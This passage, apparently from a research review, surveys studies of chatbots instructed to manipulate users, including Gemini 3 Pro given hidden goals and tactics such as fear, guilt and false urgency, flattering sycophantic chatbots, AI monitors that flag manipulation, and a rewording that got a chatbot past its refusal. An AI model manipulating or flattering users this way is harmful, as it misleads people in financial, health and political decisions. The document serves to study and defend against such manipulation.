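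AI Watchdog's best warnings reduced compliance by a quarter. This figure is not comparable to DISARM's 78%, because people would have accepted some of the chatbot's suggestions without any manipulation. If they would have accepted half of them, the manipulation raised compliance by 21.7 percentage points and the warnings removed 18 of those points, or 83%.

DISARM also told people the chatbot's goal, which may be why it worked so well. But less specific warnings can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. A brief warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively reduced the change in people's beliefs by 48.1%.

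Flattery seems harder to counter. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. But they were about as convinced that they were in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to make amends, although the data don't rule out a small protective effect.

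Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings, because the banner did not change how understood and cared for people felt. This fits Chan and Sengupta's earlier finding that flattery still has some effect after people discount it. The banner was also general, whereas DISARM pointed to particular words in a reply. An experiment that used DISARM's tags on a flattering chatbot could show whether the type of manipulation or the type of warning mattered more.

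### False alarms

Among people who saw AI Watchdog's warnings, the dog barked at an average of about four replies that the chatbot gave without instructions to manipulate, roughly a third of all its barks. When the researchers checked a sample of such replies by hand, they found manipulation in only 2%, so most of these warnings were probably false alarms.

DISARM largely avoided this problem because the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply and shared its choice with the interface. Smith and colleagues had first tried a language model that judged the text alone, but it agreed little more than chance with two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. A company that manipulates its customers is unlikely to share its chatbot's plans, so DISARM's results show what accurate disclosures could achieve, probably more than current detection software would.

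In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) measured the harm false alarms can do. They had 120 people make four decisions with AI assistants, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Two of the assistants were honest and two had a hidden goal. For some participants, another AI model monitored the conversations and sent them private advice if it flagged possible manipulation.

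The advice reduced the manipulative assistants' success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. But it also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with an honest assistant. In the hiring task, for example, the monitoring model often wrongly flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 conversations are manipulative. The advice would prevent about 35 bad decisions in those conversations and spoil about 77 good ones in the other 900. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the advice does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative.

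This is a rough estimate from a small experiment, and some of the spoiled decisions did little damage. In one task, people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder usually offered to share individual files instead. Being manipulated into a bad investment could do much more damage.

### Indiscriminate distrust

A warning that makes people suspicious of every AI system would also lead them to reject good advice. Smith and colleagues did not include an honest chatbot, so they could not tell whether DISARM made people more discerning or just more suspicious. They did ask about AI assistants in general, and agreement that assistants give useful, competent advice fell from 5.22 to 4.84 out of 7 among DISARM users and from 5.26 to 5.04 among the others, a difference that was not significant. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among DISARM users.

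Before both groups answered again, the researchers told them that the chatbot was manipulative, which probably explains part of the decline. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

People can also trust a bad assistant too much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were fairly good at resisting an assistant's false claims, but without feedback they later trusted it as much as other participants trusted a helpful one. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A warning from a separate program could confirm that it was.

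### Repeated warnings

People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which researchers call *habituation*. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, and that people are more likely to disregard a warning that interrupts them during a task. AI Watchdog's dog barked about 13 times in a session of 30 to 40 minutes, and someone who used it every day might soon start ignoring it. DISARM interrupted people only once, because early users had not wanted repeated interruptions. Both experiments measured the warnings' effects within a single session, so neither shows whether the protection would last.

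Smith and colleagues also suggest that a warning system might make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would be better off leaving. Their experiment could not test this because participants had to send at least seven messages.

### Training people beforehand

Training could prepare people for persuasion without interrupting their conversations. Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, evaluated two online courses, each about 25 minutes long, on voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. One explained why people treat technology as if it were human and how this can influence them. The other covered the design features that make assistants seem human and ways to resist their influence. Separate groups of 36 and 34 students took the courses and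 rated themselves before and after.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Course on why technology seems human | Course on recognizing and avoiding persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | 2.75 to 3.21 | 2.98 to 3.73 |
| Felt able to recognize persuasion | 3.31 to 3.08 | 3.00 to 3.44 |
| Felt able to resist it | 3.31 to 3.19 | 3.29 to 3.29 |
| Felt able to avoid it | 3.42 to 3.00 | 3.62 to 3.35 |

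Students' persuasion knowledge rose significantly in both courses, but only the course on recognizing and avoiding persuasion made them feel better able to recognize it. Neither course made them feel better able to resist it. Students in the course on why technology seems human became significantly less confident that they could avoid being influenced. Markus and colleagues suggest that these students may have realized how hard this is, so their lower ratings could be more accurate.

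The study had no comparison group, and students answered the same questions again right after a course on the subject, so some of the gains may reflect what they thought they should say. It also did not measure behavior. In the experiment near Seoul, a lesson helped many more children recognize an advergame but had little effect on which ice cream they chose. Markus and colleagues think people may need practice with realistic examples before they get better at resisting.

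AI Watchdog tested advance training more directly, by recording what people chose after a briefing. Compliance was about 12 points lower in the briefed groups than among people without help, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If a larger experiment confirmed it, briefings would have a practical advantage over a monitor. A monitor has to read every message, and in a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82% of people rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive.

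## Google DeepMind's manipulation evaluation

Warnings and training help people who are already talking to a manipulative chatbot, but companies can also test how well a model manipulates people before they release it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, finance or health, most of them after talking to the model.

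Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exaggerating a danger. Rational persuasion instead gives people evidence they can examine for themselves. The evaluation measures *efficacy* (how much the model changes people's beliefs and behavior) and *propensity* (how often it uses manipulative tactics). The two can differ, since a model might use such tactics constantly without persuading anyone, or persuade many people with honest arguments.

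### What participants saw

The researchers gave participants a different cover story in each domain. In finance and health, they told participants they were testing a new AI-powered platform. Finance participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. Health participants chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but often causes grogginess and a slower one that rarely causes it. Policy participants learned about a proposal in their own country, such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public.

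About two thirds of the participants, chosen at random, discussed the decision with Gemini in a text chat for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. For half of these people, its instructions also required specific manipulative tactics, a condition Akbulut and colleagues call explicit steering. For the other half, in the non-explicit steering condition, the instructions didn't mention those tactics and prohibited deceiving people or inventing facts.

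The remaining third read six cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards were also one-sided. In finance, for example, three praised one fund and three criticized the other, and the researchers presented them as analysts' opinions. The evaluation therefore measures only how much more a conversation with Gemini persuades people than biased static text does. A chatbot that persuaded people as well as the cards would appear to have no effect.

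### How the researchers measured influence

Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the chat or the cards. Those who started on the promoted side, or exactly in the middle, counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the promoted end of the scale. For example, someone who began at 60 had to reach at least 80. Those who started on the opposite side counted as having switched if they crossed the midpoint.

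In the policy studies, participants could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, participants could ask to see a financial adviser and invest an extra bonus of about $1 in the strategy they had chosen. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

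The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
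| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

### Large effects in finance, small ones in health

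Gemini had its largest effects in finance. When it was told to manipulate, 49% of those who already leaned toward the promoted fund strengthened that view, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. Strengthening was therefore about three times as common with Gemini. Akbulut and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.76, which is higher because odds compare the people who strengthened their view with those who did not.

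People's actions changed less than their beliefs. The manipulative chatbot raised the share who switched funds by 30 percentage points but the share who invested their bonus by only 10. Investing the bonus also doesn't clearly show influence, because people invested in whichever strategy they had settled on, and someone who had rejected the chatbot's advice could still be confident enough to invest.

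In the policy studies, both chatbots changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. The small increase in donations could be due to chance. Efficacy also includes the effect of honest arguments, so these results don't show how much of the change came from manipulation.

The results were weakest in health. The chatbot told to manipulate got more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but the chatbot given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither had a reliable effect on behavior. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found the chatbot more repetitive and less engaging in health than in the other domains.

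The cards also explain much of the difference between domains. The manipulative chatbot strengthened the views of 59% of eligible people in health and 49% in finance. It appears much less effective in health because the health cards strengthened the views of 58%, while the finance cards did so for only 17%. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions used in finance. With weaker health cards, the same conversations would have produced a larger measured effect.

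### Differences between countries

People in India, the UK and the US responded differently on every outcome in every domain. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views but more likely to act. A company that measured only the beliefs of people in the US could therefore misjudge what its model would lead people in India to do.

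These comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so they show that the populations responded differently to one-sided information, but not whether Gemini's advantage over the cards varied by country. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries, so culture may not be the only reason for the gap.

### More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

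To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight tactics in Gemini's replies:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or vilifying another group
- raising doubts about the people or institutions around the user
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers analyzed only the policy conversations, where at least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was given only a goal. But the two versions did not differ reliably on any of the four policy outcomes. Most of the chatbot's effect on policy views probably came from ordinary one-sided argument, which both versions could make openly.

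Instructions to manipulate increased influence on three of the six belief measures across the three domains, one in finance and two in health. The manipulative tactics may not have caused these increases. In health, participants rated the manipulative chatbot as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.78) and less repetitive, and these qualities may be why it persuaded more people. The chatbot given only a goal was also told not to deceive, which could have weakened its arguments.

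People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those whose chatbot vilified a group or cast doubt on institutions were more likely to. As with the bookshop chatbots' tactics, these associations may not be causal, because Gemini may have started appealing to fear when someone was already resisting.

The tactic counts are uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set. When experts labeled some of the harder examples, their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with laypeople was no better than chance. If the model missed many subtle tactics, the true difference between the two chatbots could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

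### Whether people noticed

None of the survey questions that Akbulut and colleagues list asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to persuade them. The two closest questions asked whether it gave "a balanced and objective perspective" and whether its main priority was to help the user make the best decision.

In the policy studies, participants rated the chatbot's balance at 3.70 out of 5 when it was given only a goal, even though it was arguing for one side, and at 3.50 when it was instructed to manipulate. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so some people may have sensed the additional tactics without being any less persuaded. But a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that people recognized the tactics, since those who remained unconvinced may rate a chatbot as less balanced for that reason.

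Balance ratings were lowest in health, at 2.48 and 2.64, and Gemini's advantage over the cards was also smallest there. Participants may have noticed the persuasion and resisted it, they may have found the conversation too dull to be convincing, or the health cards may have been unusually persuasive. The evaluation cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not measure whether participants recognized the persuasion or counterargued.

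The evaluation also cannot show whether an interface weakens people's defenses. Within each domain and country, both chatbots had the same model, text format and cover story, so the random assignment supports conclusions about the effect of their instructions. But Gemini's messages differed from the cards in length, wording and apparent source, and people could reply to them. The studies therefore provide good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can outperform particular one-sided cards, but not that conversation was the reason.

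Google announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that it would next investigate how audio, video and image inputs affect manipulation, along with agentic capabilities (a model's ability to carry out tasks for users). Audio and video matter here because the talking avatars in the packaging experiment influenced choices more than a text chatbot did.

### From test results to a release decision

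Google began listing harmful manipulation as a severe risk in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a company representative saying that Google had developed new evaluations with human participants. The first results for Gemini 3 Pro came out that November, and Akbulut and colleagues later expanded on them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a threshold for manipulation, called a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, which helps explain why Google used cards as its baseline. Google describes the threshold as exploratory,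 and its definition has no numerical cutoff.

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets an *alert threshold* below the critical level to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google can base an alert on expert judgment as well as test results. If a model triggers an alert, specialists examine how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response.

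Under the framework, a model below the critical level needs no further measures against this risk. If a model reaches that level, Google must reduce the remaining risk to what it considers acceptable, for example by training the model to refuse requests, monitoring its use or restricting accounts. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. When judging the remaining risk, Google may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards.

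Google still has to judge how far the odds ratio of 4.76 applies to more harmful manipulation. Moving imaginary money between two invented funds causes no severe harm, while the most effective manipulators in real life might target people's savings over several months. King acknowledges that behavior in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behavior elsewhere, and the company is considering how to ethically test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs.

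Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, partly because it expects "social defenses" to work against large-scale misuse. Those defenses presumably include people's ability to notice and resist persuasion, which the published evaluation did not measure.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a separate section on harmful manipulation. The section covers how someone might misuse the model, an assessment against the critical level, and tests by independent evaluators.

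### Other tests and the European code

Other developers and researchers test related abilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic have addressed manipulation or related risks in public documents, and in 2024 Anthropic published research on how persuasive its models were.

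In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg led a large study of political persuasion at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the study found that packing replies with facts made a chatbot more persuasive than personalizing them or using a larger model did. They note that earlier experiments of this kind measured beliefs but not behavior and did not count manipulative tactics.

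A test can also measure whether a model will agree to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions, including ones related to radicalization. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on the most extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Willingness is separate from efficacy, so a mediocre persuader that argues for anything on demand could do more harm than a highly persuasive model that refuses.

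The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation. Its description of manipulation emphasizes long conversations in which people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. An evaluation that measures only changes in belief does not show whether people noticed the influence or could have noticed it.

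### Why test in plain text, and why not stop there

A plain text test makes models easier to compare. If one company tested its model behind a charming face and another used a flat synthetic voice, any difference in persuasion might come mostly from the interfaces. Text also suits testing before release, when a company may not know what products other developers will build with its model.

Cost is another advantage. Three domains, three countries and three conditions already make 27 groups, averaging 374 people each. Adding voice and avatar versions of both chatbots in every domain and country would create 36 more groups and require about 13,500 more people. Simulated users are cheaper, but they can give different results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced participants with a language model, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics under explicit steering rose from 30.3% to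 64.5%.

However, a plain text test can underestimate a model's influence if people later encounter it in a more persuasive form. This matters under Google's framework because a model below the critical level needs no further protection against manipulation. Google's evaluation is also meant to anticipate misuse, and a fraudster could give the model a familiar face or a cloned voice.

The framework allows for broader tests. Google tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model as well as the model itself. It also considers modality (whether a model handles text, sound or images) when deciding whether an updated version has changed enough to need another assessment. Companies could use text results to compare models, and run additional tests on the voices and avatars they plan to offer or expect others to build.

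## How to test whether an interface weakens resistance

A company can compare its avatar with its text chatbot to learn which one persuades people more. To learn whether the avatar weakens resistance, the company must also measure how much knowing about the persuasion attempt protects people in each interface. None of the experiments described so far measured this, but researchers could do so by combining methods from several of them.

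In the sports shop example, researchers randomly assign half of the participants to the cartoon running coach and half to a plain text chatbot. In each half, a third talk to an agent that describes running shoes without promoting any, a third talk to an agent that promotes the $160 pair, and a third talk to the same promoting agent after reading a notice about its purpose. A design that crosses two factors like this is called *factorial*. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, quotes the statistician Yates's argument that only a factorial experiment can show whether one factor changes the effect of another.

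### Fix the messages and change one feature

Both promoting agents should send the same messages, so that any difference in persuasion comes from the interface. The coach has a face, runs a quiz and awards points, so comparing it with a text box measures the combined effect of these features. To find out which ones matter, researchers have to add them one at a time. They should also use several different coaches, since a single drawing may be unusually appealing.

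Prewritten messages make a conversation stilted because the agent can't answer unexpected questions. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their barking watchdog, they fixed when the chatbot would manipulate and which tactic it would use, but let GPT-4o choose the words. Two researchers read 150 of the chatbot's messages without knowing which were meant to be manipulative. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 messages that were meant to contain it (88%).

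Some tactics appeared in the messages more reliably than others. Both readers identified the intended tactic in all 12 messages meant to encourage something harmful, but of the 8 meant to slip in an unrequested topic, one reader identified it in only 5 and the other in 7. An interface experiment would need to run this check for each interface. Otherwise, an avatar might seem to weaken resistance only because its model used more of the planned tactics.

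Models may also refuse to persuade. While preparing the campaign experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their chatbot declined to argue for one flat-tax policy in 5 of 10 trial runs. After they reworded the policy, it argued for it in all 10.

### Include a neutral version of each interface

An interface can change people's choices without any persuasive message. A cartoon coach might make running seem more appealing, so that people spend more on shoes whatever it recommends. Subtracting the change measured with the neutral coach leaves the persuasion effect. Velez and colleagues applied the same logic to survey ratings, comparing people's opinions of each persuasive assistant with a control group's opinions of the same assistant without persuasive instructions.

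The neutral agent should discuss the same subject as the persuasive agent, for about as long, without favoring any product. Researchers can also use its users' responses to measure how often people suspect persuasion when there is none.

### Measure the choice first and recognition afterwards

People should make their choice before answering any questions about influence, because such questions can arouse suspicion. Ideally the choice is real and requires them to give something up. Researchers may have to adjust the stakes first. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their bookshop, almost everyone preferred a $2 bonus to the book they had chosen, which left little room for differences between groups. When the bonus was $1, about 35% kept the book.

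The questions about recognition can then go from open to specific, because each specific question hints at the answer. Researchers might first ask what the agent was trying to do, then whether it favored a product, and then which one. Agree-or-disagree statements should come last. In the studies of native ads, far more people agreed that a post was advertising than identified an ad without being prompted.

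Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide a ready-made set of statements about persuasion knowledge, which people rate from 1 to 7:

- The chatbot was trying to influence their opinion on the policy (average 4.87).
- They were aware during the chat that it was trying to persuade them (5.00).
- They could tell which strategies it was using (4.44).

People answered the three statements consistently, with a reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But the statements concern different things, and only the second is directly about recognition during the conversation. A playful agent might leave people aware of the persuasion but less able to identify its tactics, and an average of the three answers could hide this. Researchers should therefore report each answer separately.

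The third statement also measures confidence rather than accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers could show people the transcript after they have made their choice and ask them to mark the persuasive passages. This should work better than a flag button during the chat, because most participants in the watchdog experiment never used theirs on a manipulative message.

General knowledge about persuasion needs a separate measure, and asking right before or right after the conversation can distort the results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked about trust in AI and susceptibility to misinformation after the conversation, to avoid putting people on guard. People who trusted AI more had followed more of the chatbot's suggestions (a correlation of 0.22), but a pleasant conversation could have increased both. A survey a few weeks before the conversation would avoid both problems.

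### Randomize disclosure within each interface

If researchers randomly choose which participants to tell that the agent is trying to persuade them, they don't have to compare people who notice persuasion with people who don't, two groups that may differ in how wary they are. The notice should have the same wording for each interface and appear on a plain page before the conversation. If an agent presented as a coach delivered the notice in a cheerful voice, the disclosure would also differ between interfaces.

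The key quantity is the difference between the two interfaces in how much disclosure reduces persuasion. The earlier formula shows why. If r is the share who recognize the attempt, A the effect on them and B the effect on everyone else, the average effect without disclosure is rA + (1 − r)B. Suppose disclosure makes everyone recognize the attempt and changes nothing else. The effect then falls to A, a reduction of

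D = (1 − r)(B − A).

The next table applies this to the invented cases from the beginning, in which three different mechanisms each raised persuasion from 7.2 to 10.4 points.

| Invented case | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure | Reduction (D) | Difference from plain interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interface | 7.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | |
| Concealment | 10.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 | +3.2 |
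| Weakened resistance | 10.4 | 9.3 | 1.1 | −2.1 |
| Added appeal | 10.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

Disclosure helps most when the interface had been hiding the persuasion, and least when people already knew about it but found it hard to resist. If the interface only adds appeal, disclosure helps equally in both cases.

In a real experiment, if disclosure reduces persuasion less with the coach, the reason might be only that fewer people took in the notice. In the campaign experiment, disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 8.6 points among people who remembered it because they had seen it. If 78% remembered it with plain text and 60% with the coach, the average reductions would be 6.7 and 5.1 points, even if the coach had no effect on resistance. Researchers should report how many people remembered the notice, but they should not exclude those who forgot it, because excluding them would weaken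 the random assignment.

The coach could also be so pushy that 90% of people recognized the persuasion attempt without disclosure. Disclosure would then reduce persuasion by only 0.8 points, because most people would already know what it told them. Researchers could detect this by measuring how many people recognize the attempt when nothing is disclosed.

Equal reductions are also ambiguous, because concealment and weakened resistance can offset each other. If the coach lowered recognition to 20% and raised A from 4 to 8, disclosure would reduce the coach's effect from 11.2 to 8 points, the same 3.2-point reduction as with plain text. But the low recognition rate would show that the coach did more than add appeal.

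A larger reduction can occur without concealment. An appealing coach might multiply every effect by 1.44 instead of adding a fixed amount. Its effect would then fall from 10.4 to 5.8 points, a larger drop in points than with plain text but the same percentage drop. Researchers should decide in advance whether to compare points or percentages, and preferably report both.

### How many people the experiment needs

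The campaign experiment is a realistic starting point. Its intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (d = 0.25). Since d is the effect divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers), the standard deviation was about 27 points.

To detect a difference of δ points between two groups, an experiment needs approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

people in each, where σ is the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With δ/σ = 0.25, n is about 250.

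The key quantity combines four groups, because it is the difference between two differences. Each group adds its own random error, so the variance doubles:

n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

If disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points more in one interface than in the other, detecting this would take about 500 people in each of the four groups with persuasive agents. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

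Adjusting for the attitudes people held before the conversation greatly reduces the number of participants the experiment needs. In the campaign experiment, it reduced the standard deviation of the unexplained variation from 27.08 to 19.39 points. The required sample is proportional to the square of this number, so the adjusted analysis needs about 51% as many participants, or (19.39/27.08)².

| Difference to detect | People per group | People per group after adjustment |
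|---|---|---|
| 6.8 points between disclosure and no disclosure | 250 | 130 |
| 6.8 points between interfaces in the effect of disclosure | 500 | 260 |
| 3.4 points between interfaces in the effect of disclosure | 2,000 | 1,030 |

With the adjustment, six groups of 260 people (1,560 in total, about as many as in the campaign experiment) would be enough to detect an interface that removed all the protection disclosure gives. Detecting one that removed half of that protection would take about 4,100 people across the four persuasive groups, plus the two neutral groups. Google's manipulation evaluation had 10,101 participants, so a large company could run a study this large.

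Without the adjustment, going from 500 people in two groups to 8,000 in four is a sixteenfold increase, which matches the rule of thumb in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction is a change in one factor's effect caused by another. Its estimate has twice the standard error of a main effect's estimate, and the interaction is often about half as large as the main effect.

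Researchers who ignore this will often find nothing. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if one study has 80% power to detect an effect, a second study with equally large groups has only 51% power to show that another factor eliminates it. The post also warns against concluding that an interaction exists because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't. With 250 people per group, for example, a 5.5-point reduction with plain text would be significant and a 4-point reduction with the coach would not, but the 1.5-point difference between them would have a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

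In *How many participants do I need to test an interaction?*, Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2022) used simulations to find ways of increasing statistical power without recruiting more people. The largest gain, 75%, came from mixed designs, in which each person experiences some of the conditions. This is risky here because people can't forget a disclosure before they meet the next agent. Testing for an effect in only one direction adds 21%, but would be a poor choice when a positive difference suggests concealment and a negative one suggests weakened resistance.

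Studies that measure real choices usually need more people than studies that use attitude ratings, because a single yes-or-no choice carries less information. In the bookshop, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels. If a label's effect differed by that much between two interfaces, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 people per group. Having each person make several choices would reduce this number.

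### Hits and false alarms

Some people report bias whether or not there is any. In the bookshop, 22.3% of people reported bias when the chatbot was promoting books. To measure how well people recognized persuasion, researchers also need to know what share would have reported bias in a neutral conversation.

*Signal detection theory* combines the two. A hit is a report of persuasion when it is present, and a false alarm is a report when it is absent. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, measured in units of its spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means that the observer is more reluctant to report anything. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

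d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the bookshop's 22.3%, it is −0.76. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, an invented figure, z(F) would be −1.28 and d′ would be about 0.52. Someone with this sensitivity, shown one persuasive and one neutral conversation, would identify the persuasive one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

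| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 22.3% | 10% | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| Interface that confuses people | 22.3% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Interface that makes people less suspicious | 12% | 4.5% | 0.52 | 1.44 |

The first two interfaces have the same detection rate, but people using the second can barely tell persuasion from ordinary conversation. With the third, the detection rate falls by almost half, although people can tell the two apart as well as they can with the first. The third interface can still do harm because people miss more persuasion, but a general reminder to be careful might help them. People using the second interface need to know what to look for.

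*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gives a real example of false alarms in people's memory for notices. Of the people who had seen an AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but 29.5% of those who had seen no notice also reported a label. The intent disclosure had a lower hit rate, 79.1%, but only 1.4% of people who had seen just the AI label falsely remembered the disclosure. The d′ values are about 2.6 for the label and 3.0 for the intent disclosure, so people remembered the disclosure, if anything, more accurately.

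In the bookshop, 10.7% of people reported bias when the chatbot described all books neutrally but listed the sponsored one first. Using this as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of 0.48. However, listing a book first is also a mild form of promotion, so some of these reports may not be false alarms.

Researchers need to measure the false-alarm rate separately for users who see a warning. With the warning and labels, 39.9% of bookshop users reported bias, which would mean a d′ of 0.99 if false alarms stayed at 10.7%. If the warning also led 25% of users to report bias in a neutral chatbot, d′ would be only 0.42. Researchers can't truthfully tell users of a neutral agent that it is trying to persuade them, but they could add groups who are told only that some of the agents in the study promote products, which is true for everyone.

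Signal detection is common in research on how people judge online content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images with 1,354 participants, used it because overall accuracy mixes the ability to tell true claims from false ones with a general tendency to believe. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it to study whether people could tell AI partners from human ones. The researchers added 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and did the same for false alarms, because the z-score of a 0% or 100% rate is infinite. They also left out "not sure" answers. In an interface experiment, excluding those answers could hide an effect if the coach mainly made people unsure.

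With 500 people in each group, the d′ of 0.52 would have a margin of error of about 0.19. The difference in d′ between two interfaces would then have to be roughly 0.27 or more to be statistically significant.

### What users believe about the AI

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that persuasion experiments neglect users' *mental models* of AI, meaning their beliefs about what a system knows, how it produces its answers and whose interests it serves. One person may take a reply as expert advice while another takes it as a corporate script. Averaging results across users hides these differences, and researchers may attribute an effect to an argument when it came from users' existing beliefs about the machine.

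In a 2024 experiment, a chatbot called DebunkBot argued against conspiracy theories. The transcripts show that some participants dismissed it because they saw human weaknesses in it, such as gullibility. One complained, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." These reactions contradict the usual assumption in research on human-like machines, which is that people trust a machine more when it seems human. A cheerful cartoon coach might strengthen resistance in users who find it naive and weaken it in users who find it harmless.

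The quotations show that people react this way, but not how often or whether the reaction caused their resistance. Someone may reject an argument first and call the chatbot naive afterwards. Random assignment gives a valid estimate of an interface's average effect even if researchers don't measure users' mental models, because changing what people believe about an agent is one of the ways an interface can work. The criticism matters more when researchers try to explain the effect or predict it for other users, whose beliefs about AI may differ.

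Since the intent disclosure reduced persuasion and the AI label didn't, a useful question might be whom the user thinks the agent works for.

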